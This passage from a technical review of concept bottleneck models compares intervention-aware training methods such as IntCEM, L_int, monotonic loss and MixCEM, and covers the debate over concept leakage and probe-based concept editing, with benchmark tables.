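| CUB: IntCEM | 78.0 | 88.5 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| CUB: IntCEM, own policy | 78.0 | 94.1 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| CUB, 22 attributes: CEM | 75.5 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 91.5 |
| CUB, 22 attributes: IntCEM | 74.7 | 78.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 96.5 |
| CUB, 22 attributes: IntCEM, own policy | 74.7 | 81.7 | 90.7 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| CelebA: CEM | 31.0 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 48.1 |
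| CelebA: IntCEM | 38.1 | 42.3 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 70.0 |
| CelebA: IntCEM, own policy | 38.1 | 47.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 70.0 |

On CUB, IntCEM is one point less accurate than the baseline without corrections, but more than four points more accurate after corrections to seven concept groups. Its slightly lower starting accuracy can therefore explain little of its larger gain.

IntCEM also starts ahead on CelebA. Each label combines eight yes/no attributes, which gives 256 classes, but the concept list contains only six of those attributes. Even with all six correct, four classes remain possible, and the ordinary CBMs reached only 29 to 31 percent accuracy. IntCEM reached 70 percent, about what a model would achieve if it recognised each of the two missing attributes 84 percent of the time. Its vectors must therefore carry information about those attributes from the image into the label predictor,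 even after all the corrections.

Better questions can't make up for this difference in training. When the skyline chose the questions, a CEM reached 96.9 percent on CUB after half of the groups, below the 99.2 percent that IntCEM reached with its own policy. On CelebA, the CEM reached no more than 49 percent with the skyline.

### Is the learned policy necessary?

The learned policy seems less important than the method's name suggests. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a version of IntCEM without the policy, using random sequences of corrections. They report that training with the policy significantly improves accuracy after correction, but in their results the benefit is clear only on CelebA, where accuracy with every concept correct was 70.0 percent with the policy and 53.4 percent without it. The two versions were within 0.3 points of each other on CUB at every level of random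 correction, and were nearly equal on two tasks that involve adding handwritten digits.

IntCEM was still ahead of the CEM within five corrections on CUB when λ_roll was set to zero, which removes the imitation of the skyline. Much of the benefit on CUB apparently comes from training on longer sequences of corrections, however they are chosen. Accuracy rose more slowly when the researchers allowed only one further correction per training step, which is consistent with this explanation.

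After training, the policy also does not always select the best concepts to correct. The table compares three policies on the same IntCEMs after corrections to a quarter of the concept groups. UCP selects the most uncertain concept, and CooP combines a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the label. The digit task has a yes/no label, so its figures are AUC instead of accuracy.

| Policy | CUB | CelebA | Adding digits |
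|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM's own policy | 94.1 | 47.6 | 94.8 |
| CooP | 94.7 | 50.7 | 93.2 |
| UCP | 93.4 | 50.8 | 94.1 |

The learned policy is about 40 percent faster than CooP on CUB, but no faster than UCP, which needs no training. A developer could reasonably train an IntCEM and then use UCP to choose the questions.

Weighting the policy more heavily, by raising λ_roll from 0.1 to 5, lowered unaided accuracy on CUB from 77.8 to 76.2 percent and the average concept AUC from 93.4 to 89.6. The researchers suspect that when a model can rely on corrections, training does less to make its own concept predictions accurate. An IntCEM also took roughly twice as long to train as a CEM, because each pass through the data took about 60 percent longer and it needed more passes.

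### Trusting any corrector

All these simulations use only true corrections during training. Nothing in this training teaches a model to discount a correction, even when the image clearly contradicts it.

Suppose a model estimates from an image that the probability of a bone spur is 0.2, and a radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time reports one. If her mistakes are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a spur at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. A model trained only on accurate corrections learns to treat her answer as certain.

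Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the objection by entering wrong concept values on CUB, its 22-attribute version, and CelebA. IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after just a few wrong corrections. It dropped even further when the learned policy selected which concepts to correct, presumably because the policy selects those that affect the label most.

Ordinary CEMs tolerate a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this may be because even the wrong vector carries useful information about the image. RandInt also simulates corrections using only true values, so training on perfect corrections doesn't always make a model fragile. Wrong corrections probably hurt IntCEM more because its training makes it respond more strongly to every correction.

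This test is harsher than ordinary use, since even a careless radiologist is right much of the time. It shows how much damage each mistake can do, but not whether a fallible person would help on balance. A developer could simulate mistakes during training at the rate expected from real users, so that f learns how much weight to give their corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave error correction and human uncertainty to future work. A related method, learning to defer, trains a model to decide when to leave a judgement to someone else.

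### Newer forms of intervention-aware training

Later work simulates corrections in other kinds of models. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* freezes a trained CBM and trains only an added module that predicts how the concepts vary together. In one version, the researchers correct a fixed number of random concepts for each training image, repeat this several times, and average the losses, which makes training more stable than using a single random draw. Because the label predictor stays frozen, the model learns how a correction should change the other concepts but not how to use the corrected values.

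The table gives the results on CUB, including the area under the intervention curve, where 1 is perfect. The training times for the two post-hoc versions exclude training the original CBM.

| Model | Accuracy without help | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| Added module, no simulated corrections | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Added module, simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

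Most of the improvement came from modelling how the concepts depend on each other. Simulating corrections during training brought a small further gain but took 19 times the training time. The researchers tested only on this dataset and always corrected the same number of concepts during training.

The brain-tumour model in *TRACE* also trains on randomly corrected concepts, then recalculates the concepts that follow from them by fixed rules. An additional loss term penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the corrections. *TRACE* reports that this training contributed more to performance than any other component.

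However, the extra term could work against the purpose of correction. A useful correction has to change the model's first answer when it is wrong, but the term rewards keeping the two predictions alike. A model that ignored every correction would incur no penalty from the term. This may be one reason corrections didn't improve the model's score even in the best order, although the developers did not test this.

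When the concept list is short, a developer can train on every possible correction instead of sampling a few. Lai and colleagues' breast-ultrasound models use six groups of findings, so each image has at most 64 combinations of corrected and uncorrected groups. Training on the worst combination instead of the average reduced the useful gain from corrections but did not make the models' unaided predictions worse. On images from the datasets they had trained on, the worst-case models had slightly higher AUCs without corrections: 0.975 against 0.965, 0.885 against 0.869, and 0.728 against 0.714.

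Verghese and colleagues add terms to the training objective that penalize both the loss after all concepts are corrected and any individual correction that makes the prediction worse. Laguna and colleagues fine-tune ordinary neural networks to respond to concept edits.

Simulated corrections may matter most in models with a large residual channel, which makes it easy for the label predictor to bypass the concepts. Marcou and colleagues trained their model on the 22-attribute birds with channels of 20 (the default) and 500 numbers, each with and without an intervention-aware loss. With the default channel, the model responded to corrections even without this loss, though more strongly with it. With the larger channel, the loss kept the model responsive.

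## Whether leaked information must spoil interventions

Many researchers regard leakage as a defect that makes corrections unreliable. For a radiologist who corrects a bone spur, their argument has these steps:

1. She wants to change the model's value for the spur and nothing else.
2. In a leaky model, the spur's representation also carries other information, for example about the joint space.
3. Her correction either erases this information or leaves it in place.
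4. If the correction erases it, the label predictor loses evidence that it relied on. If the information stays, the label predictor combines it with a corrected value that it may not fit.
5. In both cases, she can't tell in advance how the grade will change.

Both possibilities in step 3 occur in real models. Corrections erase leaked information in ordinary CBMs, as the own-answers test suggested, but leave it in place in CEMs and residual channels. Step 5 is more doubtful, because CEMs often benefit from corrections even though the leaked information remains.

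*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Banerji et al., 2025) defines one score for leaked information about the label and another for leaked information about other concepts, and reports that these scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions. This correlation supports the argument that leakage harms interventions, but doesn't prove it. Joint training, for example, could contribute to the correlation because it encourages leakage and also doesn't train the label predictor on true concept values.

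### Limiting a concept to its own information

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective of CBMs, which rewards a concept's representation zⱼ for predicting the concept cⱼ but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In the worst case, zⱼ could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

Their minimal CBM adds a penalty with weight γ:

γ · Σⱼ D( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ).

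Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of the representation given the image, and q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is the distribution the model assigns to it given only the concept's value. With Almudévar and colleagues' normal distributions, the penalty for a yes/no concept is proportional to the squared distance between the encoder's output and +3 or −3, the two values that a corrector later inserts. Two x-rays that both show a spur therefore get nearly the same value, whatever else they show.

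To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They trained classifiers to predict these hidden properties, with and without access to the model's representations. The table shows the share of uncertainty about these properties that the representations removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. In MPI3D, the label is an object's shape, and the hidden property is its position along a horizontal axis. All figures are percentages.

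| Model | MPI3D: hidden information | MPI3D: task accuracy | CUB: hidden information | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The penalty works as intended, but on MPI3D it also removes most of the task accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues do not see this as a drawback. They take the drop to mean that the predictions depend less on hidden properties, since concept accuracy hardly changed.

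Ordinary CBMs also retained information unrelated to the label. In Shapes3D, another dataset of simple objects, their representations removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. Every version of the minimal CBM reduced this figure to zero.

Corrections helped minimal CBMs more than ordinary ones on CUB and on CIFAR-10, where correcting many concepts could raise an ordinary CBM's error. The low and medium penalties worked best, especially while some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal dataset AwA2, all the models leaked little and responded almost equally to corrections.

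These results are consistent with the claim that leakage harms interventions, but the comparison changes both the model and the way corrected values are chosen, because interventions on the ordinary CBM still use the percentile rule. Some of the minimal CBM's advantage may come from better-chosen values.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* describes a similar remedy that penalises I(X; C), the information that the concept representations jointly carry about the image. One version estimates it directly, and another replaces it with simpler entropy terms. On CUB, the penalty raised a jointly trained soft CBM's accuracy before correction from 70.8 to about 72.7 percent. On aPY, a varied set of object photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7 to 85.0 or 86.0 percent, depending on the version.

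The researchers also measured how impure each concept's representation was. On CUB, the penalty lowered this score for the soft CBM from 4.7 to 2.0. Removing the most predictive half of the concepts increased leakage far more than the penalty reduced it, with the score rising to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it.

Average accuracy under correction rose from 54.4 to about 65 percent on CUB and from 84.8 to about 92 percent on AwA2. The paper describes the penalised models' accuracy as rising steadily with each correction, while the soft CBM's dipped partway through. On CUB, however, a curve that starts at 72.7 percent and rises steadily can't average 65 percent, so the experiments probably used different models or settings.

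It is also unclear why the penalty helps. The researchers found that ordinary CBMs retained less information about the image than the penalised models, even though the penalty should reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary CBMs discard information indiscriminately, including features that the task needs. The method may well improve corrections, but this finding makes it weak evidence that removing information improves them.

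### Why a model might need leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections harmful but denies that it has to. The argument starts from the premise that concept lists are incomplete, because annotation is expensive and developers can't foresee every concept a task will need. Models with automatically generated lists also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests those lists are incomplete too.

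A knee model whose concepts include bone spurs but not joint space narrowing can use what the x-ray shows about narrowing only through leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga considers a model that gives up such information impractical, citing user studies in which people prioritized accuracy over interpretability.

The proposed alternative is "benign leakage". It divides each concept's representation into a part that a correction changes, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. All the remainders together are R. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

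- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder holds all the information about the label that the image contains and the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

In the knee model, sufficiency requires the remainder to indicate whether the joint space is narrow. Localization fails if the remainder also indicates whether there is a bone spur. The spur's own entry then adds little information, so the predicted label may not change even when a radiologist changes that entry.

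### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong labels after simulated corrections to every concept:

L_int = E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ].

The expression g(x | C := c) stands for the representations after someone sets all the concepts to their true values. Computing L_int takes one extra run of the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10 percent. Independent training is the extreme case of the same idea.

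A short proof connects L_int to sufficiency. Suppose a full correction gives the label predictor the true concepts C and the remainder R, and the predictor can represent the correct probabilities exactly. The lowest cross-entropy loss it can reach is then

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The model can't change H(Y | C), so minimising the loss maximises I(Y; R | C), the information the remainder adds. This proof assumes the model already keeps each concept separate from the remainder, so it doesn't show that L_int produces localization.

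Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training with L_int, the label predictor receives each true concept value in the place where the corrector writes it. Using that value is simpler than learning a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Two experiments on the 22-attribute version of CUB support this hypothesis.

The first experiment used a hybrid CBM with 500 unlabelled neurons alongside the 22 concepts. A model like this hardly responds to corrections without L_int, but it responded strongly with L_int, and after several corrections it was more accurate than an independent CBM with every concept corrected. Before any corrections, it identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for the independent CBM, although the two predicted concepts about equally well.

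The missing concepts account for only part of that 26-point gap. Correcting the listed concepts greatly improves an independent CBM on the bird task with 22 attributes, so much of its initial error comes from predicting those concepts wrongly. The unlabelled neurons probably compensate for these errors as well as for the missing concepts.

In the second experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any loss for wrong concept predictions. During training, L_int set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values, and the network learned to use them. Corrections at test time then improved its accuracy. The 22 neurons also learned to predict the concepts moderately well, with an average AUC of 80.8 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for the hybrid. The network still needed concept annotations, because L_int uses them to set the neurons.

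Adding L_int also made hybrids and CEMs respond strongly to corrections on several other tasks, including a version of AwA2 with only nine of its 85 concepts. On that version, ordinary joint CBMs trained with L_int started out more accurate than independent ones but lost accuracy when corrections began, because the corrections erased the leaked information that had made them accurate. The original objection to leakage still holds for these models.

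### Does the hybrid use concepts in the same way?

Critics of leakage also say it makes a model harder to interpret, because a user can no longer reconstruct a prediction from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this by comparing the five largest weights that the hybrid and the independent CBM assigned for each bird species, and found that an average of 4.3 were the same. Two independent CBMs from different training runs shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with an independent CBM.

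The overlap suggests that L_int makes the hybrid use the named concepts much as an independent CBM does. It is only weak evidence of how much the hybrid uses everything else, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled neurons can together outweigh five large ones, and the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the neuron's output. Debot and Marra's test, which compares a model's predictions with and without input-specific information from the channel, would measure that use more directly.

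### A correction that changes the meaning of leaked information

Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that sufficiency and localization do not rule out harmful corrections. In their Theorem 1, localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting a concept to its true value can increase the error by any amount.

They prove it with an example that has one named concept c and one hidden factor u, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The number to predict is

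y = c + b·u.

Suppose b = 10, so the hidden factor matters ten times as much as the concept, and the predicted concept ĉ is wrong 1 percent of the time. The model's residual channel stores z instead of u, where z is 0 if u equals ĉ and 1 if they differ. The label predictor recovers u by comparing z with the concept value it receives.

Before any correction, the label predictor always recovers u, because it uses the same ĉ that the model used to compute z. A correction replaces ĉ but leaves z unchanged. The table shows what happens when the true values are c = 1 and u = 0, so y = 1, but the model predicts ĉ = 0.

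| | Concept value | Channel z | Recovered u | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes a small error in the concept but causes a large one in the hidden factor. Averaged over all cases, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. The channel is still nearly sufficient, since given the true concept it lacks only about 8 percent of the information about the hidden factor (0.056 of 0.693 nats). Making concept errors rarer and the hidden factor more important shrinks this gap toward zero and makes the harm arbitrarily large.

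The example is artificial, but ordinary training does nothing to prevent a channel whose meaning depends on the predicted concepts. L_int would discourage this channel, because storing u itself would keep the error before correction at 0.01 and reduce the error after correction to zero. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions are not enough, but it doesn't show that L_int fails. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, which also depend on the label predictor.

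### Penalising each harmful step

L_int has a different weakness. It trains the model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, whereas a radiologist may correct only two out of ten. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ_(S∪{i}) − ℓ_S) ].

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one image after the corrector has set the concepts in S to their true values, and i is the next concept to correct. The penalty is zero when the next correction helps or changes nothing. Because the formula applies to each image separately, an improvement on one image can't cancel out a worse prediction on another.

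There are too many possible corrections to check during training, so the method samples five for each batch of images, anywhere from the first correction to the last. It also prevents this penalty from changing the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise lower the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately. The penalty can still change the residual channel and the label predictor.

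Verghese and colleagues first tested both losses on artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. With only five listed concepts, they could check all 120 orders in which a person could correct them. Without either loss, 84 percent of the orders at some point made predictions worse than they were with no corrections. With L_int, correcting all five concepts improved predictions on average, but correcting only some of them could still make predictions worse. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7 percent.

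They also varied how much the label depended on the hidden concepts. As this dependence grew, full corrections became more harmful and more correction orders did harm at some point. The largest harm from partial corrections did not change noticeably.

To measure how incomplete each of their 80 lists of bird attributes was, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the true values and compared its loss with that of a classifier that used only species frequencies. Harm was again greater for the more incomplete lists, but the association was modest. Even with the best list, the loss was about 60 percent of the frequency-only classifier's, so the experiment provides little evidence about nearly complete lists.

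In models trained without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 nats. Training with L_int changed this to a reduction of 0.0019 nats. The table compares models trained with L_int alone and with both losses.

| | L_int alone | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Correction orders that did harm at some point | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, on average | 0.0054 nats | 0.0004 nats |
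| Accuracy without corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The monotonic loss reduces harm, but these models gain very little from corrections. With L_int, entering 50 true values lowers the loss by only 0.0019 nats, less than half a percent of the starting loss that Lai and colleagues measured on similar models. Most of the useful information apparently reaches the label predictor through the residual channel. The experiment therefore can't show whether the monotonic loss would preserve the benefits of corrections in a model that gains a lot from them.

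The "true" values in this experiment are also individual crowdworkers' annotations, which are often wrong. Some of the harm may come from entering false values, in which case the model is responding to the correction as intended.

The monotonic loss samples corrections in random order, but real users or selection policies favour particular concepts. Verghese and colleagues suggest adapting training to the policy that people will use, and avoiding combinations of concept values that would never occur.

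### When unfamiliar images corrupt the leaked part

L_int and the monotonic loss are both computed on ordinary training images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues study what happens when an image differs from the training images, such as a noisy x-ray that a radiologist can still read.

An ordinary CBM handles noisy images well once someone has corrected every concept, because it then no longer uses the image. A CEM's vectors still depend on the image, so if noise has distorted them, the label predictor receives unfamiliar input even though every concept is right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, CEMs were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

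Their own model, MixCEM, tries to use leaked information only when the image looks familiar. It gives each concept two fixed vectors, c̄⁺ for "present" and c̄⁻ for "absent", which are the same for all images. It then adds an image-dependent vector r to each, scaled by how certain the model is about the concept:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x), and likewise for c⁻.

H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The image-dependent part keeps 92 percent of its strength at p = 0.99 and 53 percent at p = 0.9, and it disappears at p = 0.5. The model tends to be less certain about concepts in unfamiliar images, so a correction there mostly inserts the fixed vector, much as in an ordinary CBM.

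An extra loss term trains the label predictor on only the fixed vectors and the true concepts. This term resembles L_int but is stricter, because it also removes all leaked information. Training also uses RandInt to simulate corrections and drops some image-dependent vectors at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the models on pictures with up to 10 percent of the values corrupted by black and white specks. After corrections on the incomplete version of AwA2, MixCEM was up to about 48 percentage points more accurate than a CEM and up to 41 points more accurate than IntCEM. On clean pictures, it was about as accurate as IntCEM or better after corrections. Without corrections, its accuracy was at most about two points below the CEM's.

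MixCEM also helped on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds change at test time. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, MixCEM's accuracy on the new backgrounds was more than ten points higher than IntCEM's.

MixCEM's design reduces leakage poisoning, but noise still lowers the model's accuracy. On clean images from the 22-attribute bird data, MixCEM and the CEM were both right about 74.5 percent of the time. With 5 percent noise, accuracy before correction fell to 29.7 percent for MixCEM and 24.1 percent for the CEM. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images back to its level on clean ones.

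MixCEM also depends on the model detecting that an image is unfamiliar. If it makes a confident mistake about a noisy image, the distorted information passes through almost unchanged. In these tests, the simulated corrector had the true value of every concept, however noisy the image was. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't correct a concept that the noise has made unrecognisable, and the leaked information may then still do damage.

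### What remains in dispute

Both sides agree that an incomplete concept list limits the accuracy of a model without leakage, but they disagree about whether to accept that limit. Almudévar and colleagues accept lower accuracy to get a model that relies only on its named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such a model has little practical use if it is much less accurate, and that partial explanations are still useful.

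The two sides may prefer quite similar designs. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding a separate variable for label information that the concepts miss, while keeping each concept's representation pure. That would be close to the hybrid CBM that Espinosa Zarlenga trained with L_int. The two sides would still disagree about CEMs, which mix the extra information into the concepts.

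Researchers also disagree about why some models respond badly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga mainly blames training that never prepares the label predictor for corrected values. Huang and colleagues instead blame how the network organises the features behind each concept, and they measured whether these features form a coherent group or are scattered across the network. On CUB, the CEM scored 0.36 on this measure and the ordinary CBM 0.50, and the CEM also gained less from corrections. This is only weak evidence for their explanation because each model was trained once.

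A direct test would vary the amount of leakage in one type of model while keeping the training losses and the inserted values the same. It would also use reliable annotations for each image and test partial corrections on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. None of these experiments meets all of these conditions.

The case against leakage seems strongest on interpretability. A hard CBM's prediction depends only on the concept values it predicts, so those values account for the prediction even when it is wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that, with an incomplete concept list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, but it is the true label that the values can't fully account for. With a leaky model, a radiologist may agree with all ten findings and still get a wrong grade that comes from the residual channel. L_int makes such errors less likely, but when one occurs,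 she has nothing on the list to correct.

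## Intervening on networks that have no concept bottleneck

Developers train most networks without a list of concepts, so a radiologist using one has no entry for "bone spur" to correct. Researchers can still look for the concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict it from the network's hidden activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next). In 2020, Koh and colleagues objected that a probe can predict a concept accurately without showing how to change that concept alone. Many changes to the activations would turn the probe's output from "spur" to "no spur", and most would alter other things too.

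They also found that probes on ordinary networks recognised concepts less well than CBMs did. On CUB, linear probes got about 9 percent of the concept values wrong, compared with 3 percent for CBMs. On the knee x-rays, the typical error in a concept's grade was 0.68 for probes and 0.53 for CBMs.

### Searching for nearby activations

Laguna and colleagues answer the objection by searching for the smallest change that fits the correction. They split the network at one of its layers, so that the lower part computes activations z = h(x) and the upper part computes the label ŷ = r(z). The procedure has three steps:

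1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from z, using a validation set with concept annotations. The much larger training set needs none.
2. For a new image, take the corrected concept list c′ and search for activations z′ that are close to z and for which the probe's output is close to c′.
3. Pass z′ through the upper part of the network to get the new label, r(z′).

The search in the second step minimises

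λ · L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′),

where L_C is the loss for wrong concepts, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets how much a match with the corrected concepts counts against staying close.

The list c′ holds the corrector's values for the corrected concepts and the probe's predictions for the others. The search therefore incurs a penalty if it changes a concept that the corrector left alone. This partly answers Koh and colleagues' objection, but it protects only concepts on the list, and only as far as the probe can detect them.

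### The smallest edit for a linear probe

For a linear probe and a single concept, no search is necessary. Suppose the probe's logit is w·z + b and should become t. Any change to z has a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length without affecting the logit, so the shortest change lies entirely along w. Its size follows from the required change in the logit:

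z′ = z + [(t − w·z − b) / ‖w‖²] · w.

Take activations (1, 2), weights (3, 4) and a bias of −9. The logit is 3 + 8 − 9 = 2, so the probe gives the concept a probability of 0.88. The corrector says that it is absent, and the target is a logit of −2, or a probability of 0.12. The logit has to fall by 4, and ‖w‖² is 25, so the new activations are

(1, 2) − (4/25) · (3, 4) = (0.52, 1.36).

The activations have moved a distance of 0.8. Suppose that a second concept's logit is the second activation. The edit lowers it from 2 to 1.36, although the corrector never mentioned that concept. To keep it at 2, the edit must change only the first activation, which gives (−0.33, 2) and a distance of 1.33. Changing one concept alone therefore takes a larger edit when the probe reads two concepts from overlapping directions.

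### What the weight λ does

If the probe ends in a sigmoid, no finite activations give exactly 0 or 1, so the search ends at a compromise between concept loss and distance. In the one-concept example, lowering the logit by a small amount moves the activations by a fifth of that amount. With cross-entropy as the concept loss and ordinary Euclidean distance, the search stops when the probe's probability reaches 0.2/λ.

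| λ | Probability after the edit | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 (no change) | (1, 2) |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | (0.76, 1.68) |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | (0.63, 1.50) |
| 1.6 | 0.13 | (0.53, 1.37) |
| 3.2 | 0.06 | (0.44, 1.25) |

Laguna and colleagues tried these five values and found that higher ones made corrections more effective. They used 0.8 as the default without tuning it. The choice of distance also affected the results. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, corrections helped untouched networks less, and on the animal dataset AwA2 they slightly lowered performance.

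### Fine-tuning for intervenability

The upper layers of an ordinary network have never received edited activations, so they may not respond to them usefully. Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network to raise its intervenability, the expected drop in task loss from corrections. When they subtract this drop from the ordinary loss, the loss before correction cancels, and only the loss after correction remains:

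minimise over r: E[ L_Y(r(z′), y) ].

Each training step corrects a random half of the concepts, searches for z′, and adjusts only the upper part r. The lower part h and the probe stay fixed. If h changed, the activations would change too, and the probe would need retraining at every step. Keeping h fixed also means that other applications can keep using the same activations. A more general version of the loss gives some weight to the uncorrected prediction, but the experiments omitted that term, so the training does not directly preserve the network's accuracy without corrections.

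The procedure uses concept annotations only for the validation set, whereas the network that Espinosa Zarlenga made correctable with L_int needed them throughout training. A post-hoc CBM can start from the same trained network, but it discards r and trains a new label predictor on the probe's outputs. After a full correction, that predictor receives information only about the listed concepts, while a fine-tuned network can still use whatever else the activations contain.

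### Results by dataset

Laguna and colleagues compared the four kinds of model on artificial data, chest x-rays, and photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects. One version of the artificial data has a complete list of 30 concepts, and another hides 90 further concepts that affect the label. For the object photographs, an image-text model supplied the concept labels. The table shows how the models performed as a simulated corrector entered true concept values.

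| Data | Untouched network | Fine-tuned network | CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, complete list | Gains much less than the CBM | About level with the CBM | Gains strongly | Gains slightly less than the fine-tuned network |
| Artificial, incomplete list | Gains, and stays ahead of the CBM | Gains more | Behind both | Gets worse |
| Animals (AwA2) | Gains | Overtakes the CBM | Very accurate | Very accurate |
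| Birds (CUB) | Gains | Gains considerably more | Very accurate | Behind the fine-tuned network |
| Objects (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | Gains | Best of those tested | Not trained | Behind the fine-tuned network |
| Chest x-rays (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert) | No gain | Clear gain, ahead of the CBM | Behind the fine-tuned network | Slight gain, none, or harm |

The next table gives AUC for the label before any corrections. (The artificial data are the version with the complete list.)

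| Data | Untouched | Fine-tuned | CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 | 0.707 |
| AwA2 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.873 | – | 0.888 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 | 0.801 |

Without intervention, fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly on these four datasets, but on CUB the fine-tuned network was visibly worse than the original. The improvement on MIMIC-CXR does not seem to come just from training on more labelled images, because two other ways of fine-tuning on the same validation set lowered the AUC to 0.785 and 0.773.

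Fine-tuning also reduced the error in the predicted probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, which fell from 0.444 to 0.314 on MIMIC-CXR. The post-hoc CBM scored 0.301, though, so this benefit does not depend on training for intervenability.

Adding a residual channel to the post-hoc CBM improved its average performance slightly but did not make corrections noticeably more effective. Laguna and colleagues think leakage may explain why corrections hurt the post-hoc CBM when concepts are missing.

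The chest x-ray results are the most relevant to medicine but also the hardest to interpret. The label is whether the image is normal, as in Chauhan and colleagues' chest x-ray test, and the concepts are 13 individual entries such as fluid in the lungs or a fracture. A radiologist who confirms a fracture has therefore practically determined the label already. The experiment shows that fine-tuning makes a network use facts that it had not used before, but it does not show that this would help a radiologist much.

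It is also unclear how much annotation the method needs. On the artificial data, corrections still helped after fine-tuning with 0.5 percent of the 10,000 validation examples, or about 50. Laguna and colleagues did not repeat this test on images. Their validation set for AwA2 had about 7,500 images, a third as many as the training set.

### A probe can follow the wrong signal

A probe learns whatever predicts the concept, including signals that the rest of the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this can happen with linear regression. If the activations are expressed along uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight for each direction is

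covariance with the concept / (variance of the direction + penalty).

Without a penalty on large weights, a probe can give a very large weight to a direction that hardly varies. Suppose one direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance with the concept of 0.001, while a second direction, which the network actually uses, has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1. Their weights are 10 and 0.25. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 then moves the first direction by 0.1, ten times its standard deviation, and the second by 0.0025. With a penalty of 1, the weights become 0.001 and 0.2, and the smallest such edit moves the second direction by 5.

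Emneby and colleagues found this failure in the language model Llama-2-7B when they edited its representation of a person's birth year, trying to change the predicted decade to another person's. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. A penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of edits reduced it to 6.4.

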